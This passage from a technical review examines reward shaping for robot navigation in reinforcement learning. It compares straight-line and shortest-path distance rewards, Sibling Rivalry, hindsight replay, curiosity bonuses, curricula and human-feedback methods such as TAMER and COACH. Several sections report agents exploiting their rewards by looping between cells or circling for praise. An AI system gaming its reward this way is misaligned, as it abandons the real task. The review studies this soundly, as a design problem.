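But shortest-path distance requires a map, which somebody has to make and keep up to date on a real site. If the map still shows a door as open after it has been locked, a shortest path through that door also leads to a dead end.

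### An experiment with 160 training runs

Khabibullaev and Dandekar ran the most direct comparison of the two distances. They trained PPO agents with each potential, and with none, on the wall and lava grids described earlier. The agent started in one corner, the goal was in the opposite corner, and the gap moved from episode to episode. The agent had no memory and saw an area of either seven by seven or five by five cells. Each condition had ten training runs of three million steps, all with the same algorithm settings. Khabibullaev and Dandekar registered their conditions, measures and statistical tests before each experiment. They divided each distance by its starting value, so every episode began with a potential of −1.

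The shortest-path potential clearly helped on the lava grid. The table gives the average success rate over all of training, which is higher when the agent learns faster, and the success rate at the end. "Early deaths" is the share of episodes in the first 500,000 steps that ended in lava.

| View | Potential | Average success | Final success | Runs that never learned | Early deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
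| 7 × 7 | None | 56% | 76% | 1 of 10 | 22.5% |
| 7 × 7 | Straight-line | 45% | 61% | 3 of 10 | 53.3% |
| 7 × 7 | Shortest-path | 84% | 93% | 0 of 10 | 28.9% |
| 5 × 5 | None | 44% | 71% | 2 of 10 | 18.7% |
| 5 × 5 | Straight-line | 45% | 71% | 1 of 10 | 58.2% |
| 5 × 5 | Shortest-path | 79% | 89% | 0 of 10 | 43.0% |

The shortest-path potential did significantly better than the straight-line potential with both views. It also did significantly better than no shaping, though only just with the larger view (p = 0.0499 after correction for multiple tests). The straight-line potential did not differ detectably from no shaping. With the larger view, agents trained on the straight-line potential ran out of time without crossing the lava in 23% of episodes, compared with 6% for the shortest-path potential, so the gain came largely from finding the gap.

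These results settle part of the doubt that Khabibullaev and Dandekar raised about Trott and colleagues' mazes, where the reward came mostly at the end of the episode. In the grids, both potentials gave reward at every step, so the difference came from the choice of distance alone. But the grids are a much easier test than the fork. The start and goal are in opposite corners with one straight barrier between them, so the best route never has to lead away from the goal. An agent has to turn back only if it has gone past the gap. The experiment shows that shortest-path distance helps an agent find an opening, but not that this distance gets an agent through a long detour.

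#### Early deaths in the lava

Shaping made the agents die more often early in training, as Khabibullaev and Dandekar had predicted from the rule about terminal states. Lava ends the episode, so its potential must be zero. The potential everywhere around it is negative, so stepping into lava raises the potential. Halfway along a straight path to the goal, a step into lava earns about 0.5 from shaping, while the best ordinary step earns about 0.12. Over the whole episode, an agent earns the same from shaping whether it dies or reaches the goal. Only the task reward distinguishes the two outcomes, and an untrained agent has not yet learned that difference.

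The theorem therefore does not guarantee safety during training. In a simulator, a death early in training wastes only computing time, but a real robot that drives down the stairs may be too damaged to continue. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried lowering the potential next to the lava, but this did not speed up learning, and 56% of early episodes still ended in death. Such a penalty may even discourage the agent from using the gap, which is also next to lava.

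#### Twenty failures without potentials

As a control, Khabibullaev and Dandekar rewarded agents for every reduction in straight-line distance but did not penalize them for moving away. None of the 20 runs learned either task, and in almost every test episode the agent moved in a loop. The arithmetic resembles that of the bicycle example. An agent can move between two neighbouring cells and back in six actions, including turns, and earn up to 0.118 each time. Repeated indefinitely with a discount factor of 0.99, the loop yields a return of about 2.0, comparable to the return for reaching the goal.

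These agents had the worst reward but the lowest early death rate on the lava grid, 7.7%, presumably because an agent that shuttles between two cells seldom touches the lava. The safety figures alone would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing among the rewards.

#### Loops that shifting the potential did not cure

On the wall grid with the larger view, all three versions had average success rates of 88% to 90%, which left little room for shaping to help. With the smaller view, shaping seemed to reduce success. The average was 94% without shaping and 82% with the straight-line potential, a statistically significant drop. With the shortest-path potential it was 65%, because three of the ten runs never learned. The drop to 65% was not statistically significant, but in those three runs the agents circled until time ran out in almost every training episode.

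Khabibullaev and Dandekar first suspected the discount factor. When the potential is negative, an agent that stands still earns a small shaping reward at each step, because γΦ(s) − Φ(s) is positive. Far from the goal, these rewards can add up over 324 steps. In the failed runs, the agent earned an undiscounted reward of 2.51 to 2.77 in episodes that timed out, but only 2.11 to 2.14 in episodes where it reached the goal.

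To test this explanation, Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1 to the potential so that standing still would be penalized. Two of ten runs still never learned, and the agents looped about as often as before. Learning was also slower than with no shaping. The small reward for standing still therefore can't be the whole explanation, and neither can the small view, since all ten unshaped runs learned with it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest that the value function may be unable to predict the shaping rewards from such a small view, or that the automatic rescaling of rewards may interfere, but they tested neither idea. They also chose this follow-up after seeing the earlier results, and ten runs is a small sample.

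They had also asked whether shaping helps more when the agent sees less. They found no detectable difference, but the uncertainty was large.

### Progress rewards that the theorem does not cover

Many robotics papers reward the reduction in distance, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without the discount factor. In *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used this form to train magnetically steered microrobots to navigate simulated blood vessels. They call it potential-based shaping with a shaping discount of 1, and they compared it with "direct" shaping, where the reward at every step is minus the straight-line distance. They point out that under direct shaping, a robot at distance 10 receives −10 whether it has just come from 12 or from 8, so the reward doesn't show whether the last action helped.

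The progress reward led to faster learning. It also kept working when Sun and colleagues multiplied its weight by factors from 0.1 to 10, while the results of direct shaping varied widely. On open maps of increasing size, the progress reward stayed reliable, but direct shaping and the sparse reward became unstable. On the 32-by-32 map, direct shaping was even slower than the sparse reward. These maps had no obstacles, however, so they test only how well a reward guides a robot across open space, not whether it gets the robot out of a dead end. In the vessels, the robots learned to round a sharp corner within 194 seconds of training, even though the reward used straight-line distance. Robots that left the vessel restarted from a random position, which may have helped for the same reason that starting some episodes inside the detour helps in the fork.

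Leaving out the discount factor has a cost when the return itself is discounted. The progress reward splits into two parts:

$$\Phi(s')-\Phi(s) = \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\right] + (1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s')$$

The part in brackets is correct shaping. When Φ is minus the distance, the rest is a small distance penalty at every step, the same kind of reward that made the dead end optimal in the previous section. With a discount factor of 0.99, this penalty is too weak to make the dead end optimal in the fork. A perfect detour earns 5.26, including the reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and the dead end earns 2.97. With a factor of 0.9, the detour earns 1.17 and the dead end 2.71, so the progress reward favours the wrong branch. Correct shaping with the same factor would still favour the detour, by 5.25 to 5 in a long episode.

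With shortest-path distance, the extra penalty also favours the detour. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) used such a reward for drones in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*. Before training, they computed the distance from every point to the goal with Dijkstra's algorithm, which extends breadth-first search to steps of unequal length. They rewarded the drone for each reduction in this distance and capped the reward to keep training stable. The drone received a depth image, its own motion and the target's position, but not the map.

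Zhang and colleagues then tested the trained drones in eight unfamiliar simulated courses full of poles, frames and leaning cylinders, with 50 flights in each. The table compares the two distances before any special safety measures were added.

| Target speed | Success with straight-line distance | Success with shortest-path distance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 51.75% | 62.25% |
| 5 m/s | 35% | 67.75% |
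| 7 m/s | 21.25% | 56.25% |
| 9 m/s | 0% | 43.75% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the large gain from shortest-path distance to avoiding local minima such as U-shaped traps. This is plausible, but the success rates do not separate drones that got stuck from drones that crashed. The gap is smallest at 3 m/s and much larger at higher speeds, where a drone has less time to react, so some of the gain may come from choosing a clear route early enough to avoid a collision. Adding a reward for keeping clear of obstacles and a filter that corrected dangerous commands raised success to 100% at 5 m/s, but only to 47.5% at 9 m/s.

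### Learning the distance from experience

A robot without a map can try to learn distances from its own movements. *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues, 2019) defines the *dynamical distance* from one state to another as the average number of steps the current policy takes between them, counting only episodes in which it visits both. If the robot was in one state at step 10 and in another at step 25, the pair becomes a training example with a distance of 15. A neural network learns to predict these distances, and the reward is the negative of the predicted distance to the goal. The method alternates between updating the distance and improving the policy.

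Because the definition counts only successful trips, the distance does not reflect risk. Hartikainen and colleagues give the example of a two-step route that often ends in failure and a three-step route that always works. The learned distance is 2 no matter how often the short route fails. To discourage risky routes, they train the policy to minimise the sum of distances over the whole episode, which penalises ending up far from the goal. In their simulated valve-turning task, this worked, but moving to the state with the smallest distance did not. They say they don't fully understand why, since the simulation had no randomness to make any route risky.

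For the robot in the fork, ignoring failures could be useful. A single completed detour gives training examples in which the goal is 14 steps from the fork, and thousands of failed attempts do not dilute them. But the robot must complete the detour at least once, recently enough that the examples are still in the training data. The detour must also fit within one episode, because longer trips never appear in the data. Hartikainen and colleagues acknowledge that this omission makes long distances look shorter than they are, though they did not find it a major problem.

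Hartikainen and colleagues tested whether learned distances respect walls in an S-shaped maze. The network's distances closely matched the true ones, but each training episode began at a random place in the maze. The robot saw the regions beyond the walls from the start, so it never had to discover them from one fixed position, which is the hard part of the fork. They also prove that, if actions have predictable effects, alternating between the two updates leads to shortest paths. The proof compares the number of steps that successive policies need to reach the goal, so it assumes a policy that already gets there.

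*Reinforcement Learning with Goal-Distance Gradient* describes a different way to learn distances, which does not need a completed trip for every example. A network estimates D(s, g), the smallest number of moves from state s to goal g. After each move to a new state s′, the algorithm adjusts the estimate towards

$$D(s,g) = 1 + D(s',g), \qquad D(g,g) = 0$$

A second network predicts where an action will lead, and the policy learns to pick actions whose predicted outcome has a smaller distance to the goal. The method can also look for a *bridge point*, an intermediate state b for which D(s, b) + D(b, g) is smaller than D(s, g), and send the robot there first. The robot then has to learn to move towards a temporary goal instead of away from the final one, which is easier.

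In a simulated city with up to nine obstacles on a route, the goal-distance method succeeded about half the time without bridge points and about 80% of the time with them. Two standard methods, DDPG and a version of DDPG that learns from relabelled goals, stayed near 20%. The map described earlier, with a trap near the goal, is the more relevant test. DDPG failed on it with both a distance reward and a sparse one. The goal-distance method first fell into the same trap but later left it and reached the goal. It did equally well with and without bridge points, so they cannot explain the escape.

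The paper does not isolate the cause, but the update rule suggests one. Suppose the network's estimates start near zero, which is far too low. While the robot is stuck against a wall in the trap, its position doesn't change, so each update moves D(s, g) toward 1 + D(s, g). The estimate keeps rising until some other place looks closer to the goal. The low starting estimates play the same role as the optimistic starting guess in Wiewiora's argument. A fixed straight-line reward has no such mechanism, because the trap stays at the same distance however often the robot gets stuck there. The evidence comes from only one map, and neural networks don't always update as neatly as the rule suggests.

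### Distances to places the robot has never been

Suppose the robot at the fork has only ever driven into the dead end. Its data include the three steps from the fork to the dead end, but no trip to the goal. A network trained on these data will still estimate the distance to the goal, because it produces a number for any input. If its inputs are coordinates, it will probably give nearby points similar distances, and the dead end is only two units from the goal in a straight line. The learned distance may then repeat the straight-line error where the robot needs a better estimate. Hartikainen and colleagues warn that a learned distance is meaningful only for states like those in its training data. They therefore choose each goal from states the robot has already reached, and a person makes that choice in their experiment with a real robotic hand.

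No method can work out from experience alone whether an unvisited corridor is open, so it has to guess. A robot that treats unvisited places as close to the goal until it learns otherwise will explore them, including many corridors that lead nowhere. If it treats them as far away, it will stay where it is and never collect the data that would correct a wrong guess.

Training in other places can improve the guess. Khabibullaev and Dandekar moved the gap in every episode, and Zhang and colleagues tested their drones on courses the drones had never flown. In both experiments, the agents learned from shortest-path distances on maps they could not see, then navigated new layouts with no distance information beyond their observations. They had learned habits that usually get an agent past obstacles, such as following a barrier to its gap, rather than the distances in one building. The training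 layouts must resemble the real ones, because a robot that has practised only on short barriers is unlikely to have learned to take a detour that first leads away from the goal.

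## Getting out of a local optimum without human help

In the fork example, the robot ends up in the dead end if it stops entering the detour before learning to complete it. A remedy can keep the robot trying the detour for longer or help it complete the detour sooner. Researchers have built both kinds of methods without relying on a map or human help, and have tested them mostly in simulated mazes.

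### Two runs from the same start

When a robot is stuck in a local optimum, its runs keep ending in the same place, so the end points mark where the trap is. Trott and colleagues used this in Sibling Rivalry, the method they developed in 2019 after their experiments with the warped track. The robot makes two runs, called siblings, with the same policy, start and goal. Each run's end point then serves as an "anti-goal" for the other, a place to avoid. If a run misses the goal and ends at s, while its sibling ended at ḡ, the run's reward is

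$$r' = \min\{0,\; d(s,\bar g) - d(s,g)\}$$

A run scores 1 if it reaches the goal. Otherwise, its score is its distance from the sibling's end point minus its distance from the goal, capped at zero.

The algorithm always trains on the run that ended further from the goal. It trains on the nearer run only if that run reached the goal or if the two runs ended within ε of each other, a distance the designer sets. PPO or a similar algorithm updates the policy as usual. The value function receives the anti-goal as an input but the policy does not, so the trained robot can work without a sibling.

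Suppose one run in the fork stops in the dead end, at distance 2 from the goal, and its sibling fails on the detour, at distance 7. The two end points are 6 apart, and ε is 5. The failed detour earns −7 + 6 = −1. The dead end would earn −2 + 6 = 4, which the formula caps at 0. That is still the higher reward, but the algorithm leaves out the dead-end run because it ended nearer the goal and the end points are more than ε apart. When both runs stop in the dead end, the algorithm uses both, and each earns −2 + 0 = −2. Because the value function depends on the anti-goal, PPO compares runs that had the same anti-goal. When the anti-goal is in the dead end, a failed detour earns −1 and another trip to the dead end earns −2, so PPO makes the detour more likely.

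For runs with this anti-goal, the slope of the expected reward in p, the probability of entering the detour, changes from 8q − 5 to 2q + 1, which is positive even for a robot that never completes the detour. The result does not depend on the choice of 6. One end point is 7 from the goal and the other is 2, so they must be at least 5 apart, and a failed detour therefore never earns less than −2.

Once one sibling reaches the goal, the anti-goal and the goal nearly coincide, so the two distances in the formula nearly cancel and a failed run earns about 0 wherever it ended. The reward therefore turns into the sparse reward as the robot learns the task, and the designer does not have to phase out the distance terms.

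### The maze results of 2019

Trott and colleagues compared Sibling Rivalry with PPO using the plain distance reward, and with two methods using a sparse reward. One of these added hindsight replay, which reuses failed runs as practice for other goals. The other added a curiosity bonus, which rewards surprising outcomes. The table shows in how many of five training runs the robot found the goal.

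| Method | Point maze | Ant maze |
|---|---|---|
| Plain distance reward | 0 | 0 |
| Hindsight replay | 1 | 3 |
| Curiosity bonus | 1 | 2 |
| Sibling Rivalry | 5 | 5 |

The point maze is the ten-by-ten maze described earlier, in which the robot cannot see the walls. The ant maze is the U-shaped one with the four-legged robot. In the ant maze, a high-level policy chose a new target position every 20 steps, and a low-level policy moved the robot towards it. The methods differed only in how they trained the high-level policy. The three hindsight runs that found the goal there never reached a high success rate.

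Five runs per method is a small sample, but the difference between ten successes out of ten and none is large. The comparison with plain distance reward is the best controlled, because both methods used PPO and the same distance. Hindsight replay used a different learning algorithm, which may partly explain its failures.

The algorithm's weak point is that it depends on the choice of threshold ε. In the point maze, Trott and colleagues tried every whole number from 0 to 10, and only intermediate values worked. With low values, the algorithm discarded most of the nearer runs, and the robot wandered without making much progress. With high values, it kept so many of them that the robot settled in the same corridor as under the plain distance reward.

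Trott and colleagues found that the range of good values for ε shrinks as the distance reward becomes more misleading. In a straight corridor, where distance is a good guide, Sibling Rivalry succeeded with every value tested. It also solved the U-shaped mazes with arms of different lengths, but in the longest one success depended strongly on ε. A designer who doesn't know the maze can't tell in advance which value to use, and has to find one through more training runs. Curiosity and hindsight replay failed in both the longest U and the longest corridor, where the goal was far away but there was no trap.

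Sibling Rivalry also needs complete episodes and control over where they begin, although siblings do not have to start from exactly the same point. In the point maze, the robot learned faster when siblings started from different random points in the same corner than when they started from the same point.

### Turning failures into practice

Hindsight experience replay, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, changes the robot's training data but not its reward function. After a failed run, the algorithm stores a copy of the run with the goal changed to the place where the robot ended up, so the copy counts as a success and earns the sparse reward. The method requires a policy that takes the goal as an input, a program that can recompute the reward for any goal, and a learning algorithm that can use stored runs. This last requirement rules out PPO, which learns only from fresh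 data.

In the fork, hindsight replay treats a run that stops halfway along the detour as a successful trip to the halfway point, so the robot can learn the detour in pieces without ever completing it. But it also treats a run into the dead end as a successful trip to the dead end, and early in training most runs end there. How the robot behaves when given the real goal depends on how its network generalises from the places it knows, and the one nearest the goal is the dead end, two units away. Trott and colleagues blame this kind of failure for hindsight replay's poor results in their mazes, where practice at the places the robot reached did not carry over to the goal. In their bit-flipping task, by contrast, hindsight replay learned quickly, since the rule "switch the wrong pixels" is the same for every picture.

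In *Human-Aware Robot Navigation via Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight Experience Replay*, Li, Lu and Meng (2021) compared hindsight replay with a tuned distance reward. A simulated robot had to cross a circle with a radius of four metres while five simulated people, who did not make way for it, crossed too. At each step, the distance reward subtracted 0.002 times the robot's distance to the goal, a weight that Li and colleagues chose after several trials.

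| Training method | Reached the goal | Collided | Average time when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward only | 0% | 0% | – |
| Tuned distance reward | 78% | 22% | 11.5 s |
| Hindsight replay with a curriculum | 97% | 3% | 12.3 s |

Li and colleagues needed the curriculum because the robot hardly ever succeeded among five people when trained with hindsight replay alone. They first trained the robot with one person, where hindsight replay alone reached nearly 100% success, and then continued with five. The distance-reward robot had no such preparation, so we cannot tell from the table how much of the gain came from hindsight replay. The table is also weak evidence about local optima like the one in the fork, because every failure under the distance reward was a collision rather than a robot standing still at a dead end. The people also kept moving, so any obstruction soon cleared.

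### Rewarding the unfamiliar

A curiosity bonus rewards the robot for reaching states that are new to it. In one version, a second network learns to predict the result of each action, and the bonus is its prediction error. In another, random network distillation, a network learns to reproduce the output of a fixed random network in the states the robot visits. The bonus is again the error, which is small in familiar states and large in new ones.

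Suppose a run down the fork's detour earns B more in novelty bonus than a run into the dead end. Under the distance reward, the slope in p becomes 8q − 5 + B, so a bonus above 5 makes training favour the detour from the start. But the bonus shrinks as the robot practises, and B has to stay above 5 − 8q until q passes 62.5%. For example, if B falls below 3 while the robot still completes the detour only one time in four, training discourages the detour again.

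Even a bonus that lasts can lead the robot away from the goal. Trott and colleagues also tested a reward for the number of grid regions the robot visited in each episode. With this reward, the robot found the goal slightly faster than with Sibling Rivalry but solved the mazes less consistently. A robot can visit many regions without going near the goal, and it may earn more by taking a long route than a direct one.

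In 2019, random network distillation never found the goal in the point maze. More recent methods do considerably better. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called DEVOTE, which makes three main changes. It uses a measure of novelty that stays high far from the robot's data. It trains a value function for novelty, so that a familiar corridor has a high value if it leads somewhere new. It also regularly moves the exploring networks part of the way back to random weights, because networks trained on a changing target for long enough tend to lose the ability to learn. Without these partial resets, exploration eventually stalled in a U-shaped maze with no reward.

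One of their tests closely matches the problem of the fork. A simulated four-legged robot earned a reward for its speed towards the goal, and a wall blocked the direct way. The reward helped it learn to walk but also led it into a local optimum. Over 40 million steps and five training runs, DEVOTE earned the highest return of the five methods tested, which included random network distillation, and found the goal earliest. In a spiral maze without rewards, DEVOTE covered more ground than any other method. Random network distillation failed to explore there, as it had in Trott and colleagues' maze.

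*Stochastic MeanFlow Policies* (2026) introduces a policy that can represent several quite different actions for the same state, such as going left or right round a wall. The paper reports that the new method learned to reach the goal, and kept reaching it, in four further ant mazes with sparse rewards. All the methods compared received the same kind of novelty bonus, so the experiment tests the policy and not the bonus. The mazes also had no distance reward, so no dead end gave more reward than exploring.

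### Fewer and longer decisions

Whereas curiosity makes a long detour more attractive, hierarchical learning reduces the number of decisions it requires. A high-level controller picks a behaviour, such as "move left", and a low-level policy carries it out for many steps. A robot that picks each move at random from four directions completes a given 20-move route about once in a trillion episodes. If the route consists of four straight legs, and the robot picks a random direction for each leg and keeps to it for the right time, it succeeds about once in 256 episodes.

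Henaff and colleagues tested a hierarchical agent in the G-shaped maze where ordinary PPO agents failed in all ten runs. The reward was the change in straight-line distance to the goal. The agent's controller chose among five behaviours, one for moving in each of four directions and one for getting closer to the goal, and decided how long each would last. The agent reached a success rate of about 70%.

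The hierarchy alone was not enough, since a hierarchical agent trained only on the task reward stayed at zero, just like the ordinary agents. The four directions also gave the agent considerable help, because a designer chose them knowing that moving in straight lines is useful in a maze. Henaff and colleagues showed in two small video-game tasks that an agent can learn its own behaviours instead, more slowly but with similar final results. They did not try this in the G-shaped maze.

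### Easier goals first

A curriculum starts with easy versions of a task and moves on to harder ones. For a robot in a maze, this usually means practising on intermediate goals, which are easy to choose if somebody knows the route. *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* places ten waypoints along the known path through its maze and rewards the robot for progress through them in order. A robot that has passed four waypoints and is halfway to the fifth has a progress score of 0.45. Straight-line distance works here as long as no wall stands between consecutive waypoints.

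Without a known route, the algorithm has to choose the goals itself. The robot learns nothing if they are too easy and only fails if they are too hard. *Probabilistic Curriculum Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares goals from a learned curriculum with goals drawn evenly at random in a 21-by-21 maze. The robot reached only 27% of the maze's goals with the learned curriculum, compared with 19% with random goals.

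The curriculum in that test had to cover the whole maze, while a robot that needs to reach one dock can concentrate on goals that bring it nearer to the dock. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *DISCOVER*, choose each practice goal g from the places the robot has already reached, by maximising

$$\alpha\left[V(s_0,g)+\beta\,\sigma(s_0,g)\right] + (1-\alpha)\left[V(g,g^*)+\beta\,\sigma(g,g^*)\right]$$

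Here s₀ is the start and g* is the real goal. V is minus the estimated number of steps from one place to another, and σ is the disagreement among several networks that each estimate V. The first bracket favours goals that the robot can reach or is unsure of reaching, and the second favours goals that seem or might be close to the real goal. The algorithm adjusts α so that the robot reaches about half of its practice goals. After reaching one, the robot acts at random until the episode ends, which sometimes takes it somewhere new. The method also uses hindsight replay.

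In the fork, this rule can make the same mistake as a distance reward and then correct it. Let α be 0.5 and β be 1. Suppose the networks at first estimate the distance from either point to the real goal as a straight line, with a disagreement of 5. The dead end is 3 steps from the start, with no disagreement. A point on the detour is 5 steps from the start, with a disagreement of 3, and lies at distance 7 from the goal. The dead end scores 0 and the detour point scores −2, so the robot practises reaching the dead end. But every step that fails to reach the real goal gives a reward of −1, so the estimated distance from the dead end to the goal grows with experience. Once the networks agree that this distance is 17 steps, its true value, the dead end scores −10 and the robot practises the detour.

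Diaz-Bone and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the number of episodes their method needs grows in proportion to the length of the shortest route to the goal and does not depend on the size of the maze. One assumption is that the robot can judge the way ahead from its past trips, which is difficult when a wall hides a long detour. In simulated navigation and manipulation tasks with sparse rewards, the method reached goals that agents driven by curiosity never reached.

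### Rewards that change during training

Sibling Rivalry and curiosity both change the reward as the robot learns. Bahrpeyma (2026) surveys such methods in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* and notes that the classical guarantee for potential-based shaping covers only a fixed potential. A later proof by Devlin and Kudenko extends the guarantee to changing potentials. Okudo and Yamada (2021) cite this proof in *Reward Shaping with Subgoals for Social Navigation*, where they learn the potential during training from intermediate states that people choose. The shaping rewards still cancel if the robot loses the same amount on leaving a state as it gained on entering it. An algorithm that learns from stored runs can break this condition by mixing rewards from old and new potentials. According to Bahrpeyma, researchers also don't yet know how fast a reward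 can change without making learning unstable.

*From Connectivity to Rewards* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test of a changing reward in mazes. The method builds on existing hierarchical learners, in which one policy proposes subgoals and a lower-level policy earns minus the straight-line distance to the current subgoal. The lower-level policy can therefore get stuck behind a wall even if the task has a sparse reward. As the robot explores, the method builds a graph of visited states, linking those the robot passes through within a few steps of each other. A network learns from the graph how well any two states connect. Both policies then earn extra reward for good connections, so a subgoal just behind a wall becomes less attractive.

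The graph is unreliable at first, so the extra reward starts at zero and rises gradually. It later falls back to zero, because it is not potential-based and could otherwise change which policy is best. The table shows final success rates in two ant mazes, averaged over ten runs of 20,000 episodes each.

| Hierarchical learner | U-shaped maze, original | U-shaped maze, with graph reward | W-shaped maze, original | W-shaped maze, with graph reward |
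|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIRO | 72% | 87% | 53% | 66% |
| HRAC | 74% | 84% | 59% | 70% |
| HESS | 80% | 95% | 74% | 80% |
| HLPS | 78% | 95% | 76% | 83% |

The graph reward helped all four learners in both mazes. When only the lower policy received it, success in the U-shaped maze still rose by 9 to 13 percentage points, which fits the idea that straight-line distance had misled that policy. However, every learner already solved the mazes more than half the time on average, so the results do not show whether the graph reward would help a robot that never succeeds. The graph contains only places the robot has visited, so it cannot reveal an unexplored detour.

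Learned progress rewards depend even more on earlier success. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, train a network to tell the steps of successful runs from those of failed ones. The robot then earns the sparse reward plus a term proportional to

$$\log\frac{w^+(s,a)}{w^-(s,a)}$$

where w⁺ is the share of successful runs that contain action a in state s at a given point in the run, and w⁻ is the same share for failed runs. A cap keeps this term between −β and β, where β is a limit that the designer chooses.

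Suppose the robot in the fork has completed the detour once and failed 1,000 times, 900 times in the dead end and 100 times on the detour. It entered the detour in its one successful run and in 10% of the failed ones, so entering the detour earns log 10, or about 2.3, unless the cap is lower. It entered the dead end in no successful run, so entering the dead end earns −β. One success is thus enough to make the reward favour the detour. Without any success, w⁺ is zero everywhere and every recorded action earns −β, so the reward doesn't distinguish between the two branches.

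Tsao and colleagues prove that their reward preserves the best policy when actions have predictable effects. In their experiments with robot arms, it roughly halved the training needed to raise a large pretrained model's success rate from 10–30% to 90%. They did not test mazes or navigation. A robot that sometimes completes a detour might benefit in the same way, but one that always stops at the wall would first need another method to find the goal.

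### What a human teacher would have to beat

Sibling Rivalry found the goal in all ten of its runs in the two main mazes, without a map or human labels. A plain distance reward failed in all ten, so an experiment that compares human feedback only with that reward is a weak test of the feedback.

The automatic methods need a lot of practice. DEVOTE's ant-maze test took 40 million steps, which would take a real robot 46 days at ten steps per second. Zhang and colleagues used 20,000 episodes per run, and Sibling Rivalry needs further runs to find a good ε. That much practice is feasible in a simulator, where human help would have to save a great deal of computing to be worth the trouble. On a real robot without a good simulator, a few minutes of a person's time could replace weeks of driving.

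The person also often has information that the robot lacks. Someone watching from above can see the walls and the gap, so they effectively have a map. A designer with that map could instead set a few waypoints or compute the shortest-path distance that Khabibullaev and Dandekar used, and feedback would have to outperform those methods too. Feedback has the clearest advantage where nobody can draw the route in advance but a person can still recognise a promising run.

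## Human feedback on individual actions

A person who can see the whole route can approve the first step of a detour even though the distance reward penalises it. In the fork example, feedback on individual actions could raise p, the probability that the robot enters the detour, or q, the probability that it then reaches the goal.

### Predicting the trainer's approval

Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013), in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, taught a robot with TAMER, a method that replaces the reward with a person's approval. The trainer presses one button for good behaviour and another for bad. Because people take a moment to react, the program credits each press to what the robot did between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds earlier. A learning algorithm then fits a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the trainer's score for action a in state s, and the robot chooses

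$$a = \arg\max_{a}\hat H(s,a)$$

The robot doesn't add up future rewards, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. TAMER assumes that the trainer has already considered the long-term consequences of an action when judging it.

In the fork, this removes the 62.5% threshold. Suppose every prediction starts at zero and the robot drives into the dead end. The trainer disapproves, the prediction for that branch falls to −1, and the robot takes the other branch next time, even if it has never completed the detour. If there are four possible moves at each of the detour's 14 steps, and nothing learned at one step carries over to another, the trainer needs to disapprove at most 42 times. But the trainer has to know the way and judge every move. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this burden and note that a robot that planned ahead could instead learn from approval of the outcome.

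The robot, Nexi, learned five behaviours towards an object that the trainer moved around the floor, such as driving up to it, stopping at a conversational distance and turning away from it. The first author was the only trainer. Until the team added an alarm, many early sessions failed because the object had left the range of the tracking cameras, so the trainer was judging actions in a situation that the robot did not perceive. The study shows that a skilled person can teach simple navigation in minutes, but it provides little evidence about detours. There were no walls in the way, and Nexi's only inputs were the distance and angle to the object, so it could not have distinguished an open path from a blocked one.

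### Why praise and planning can conflict

A robot that plans ahead should need less instruction, but Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found that people's habit of praising undermines this advantage. In data from two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more praise than criticism overall, including eight whose Tetris-playing agents could not clear ten lines a game. If a robot earns an average reward of 0.5 per step by walking in a circle, then with a discount factor of 0.99, circling forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.99), or 50. Reaching the goal ends the episode and the praise, so a robot that plans ahead may prefer to stay in such a loop, which Knox and Stone call a positive circuit.

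Online workers trained a simulated robot in a grid of 30 cells, where walls made the shortest route 19 moves long. The robot had a map and planned its moves to maximise predicted approval. It did worse the further ahead it planned. Of the 42 approval functions that the trainers produced, 35 contained a loop of moves that earned more praise than criticism.

A second task, mountain car, is closer to the detour problem. An underpowered car has to back away from its goal to build up enough speed to climb a hill, so a distance reward would penalise part of the right behaviour. Nineteen people had trained cars with TAMER. When Knox and Stone trained new cars on those people's predicted approval, the cars did best with low discount factors. With a factor of 1, all 19 approval functions led to the worst possible result. Judgements of single actions can therefore teach an agent to move away from its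 goal, as long as the agent does not try to accumulate approval. However, the task had no distance reward for the trainers' feedback to overcome.

Knox and Stone removed most of the conflict in the grid by sending the robot back to the start whenever it reached the goal, so that reaching the goal no longer ended the praise. Robots with a discount factor of 0.99 then learned about as well as short-sighted ones. They then blocked the learned route two cells from the goal, which turned it into a dead end. Among the robots that had learned the original task, 9 of 19 with a factor of 0.99 found another way to the goal, compared with 1 of 14 with a factor of 0.9 and none with lower factors. Planning helped, but the robot needed its map to plan.

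When the robot mostly updated its estimates for places near its current position, as many learning algorithms do, it took a median of 250 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 70 for full planning. Knox and Stone suspect that praise made familiar places look better than unvisited ones, which still had a value of zero. Praise for actions near the goal might have drawn the robot there, but the trainer could not give it until the robot got close. Praise can thus keep a robot in familiar territory even without a distance reward.

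### Two methods called COACH

Two unrelated methods share the name COACH. In the first, which stands for "corrective advice communicated by humans", the trainer indicates the direction in which an action should change. Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies Based on Deep Neural Networks*, adapted it to neural networks. If the robot takes action a, the network learns to produce the following action instead:

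$$a_{\text{new}} = a + h\,e$$

Here h is the direction of the correction, +1 or −1, and e is its fixed size. Suppose the robot at the fork steers at −0.8, towards the dead end, and the trainer signals "right". With e = 1, the new target is 0.2. The method also stores each correction and trains on it again later.

Unlike PPO, this method can deliberately move the policy towards an action the robot has never tried. It uses no reward, so the robot is not penalised for taking a detour. As with TAMER, however, the trainer has to know the route.

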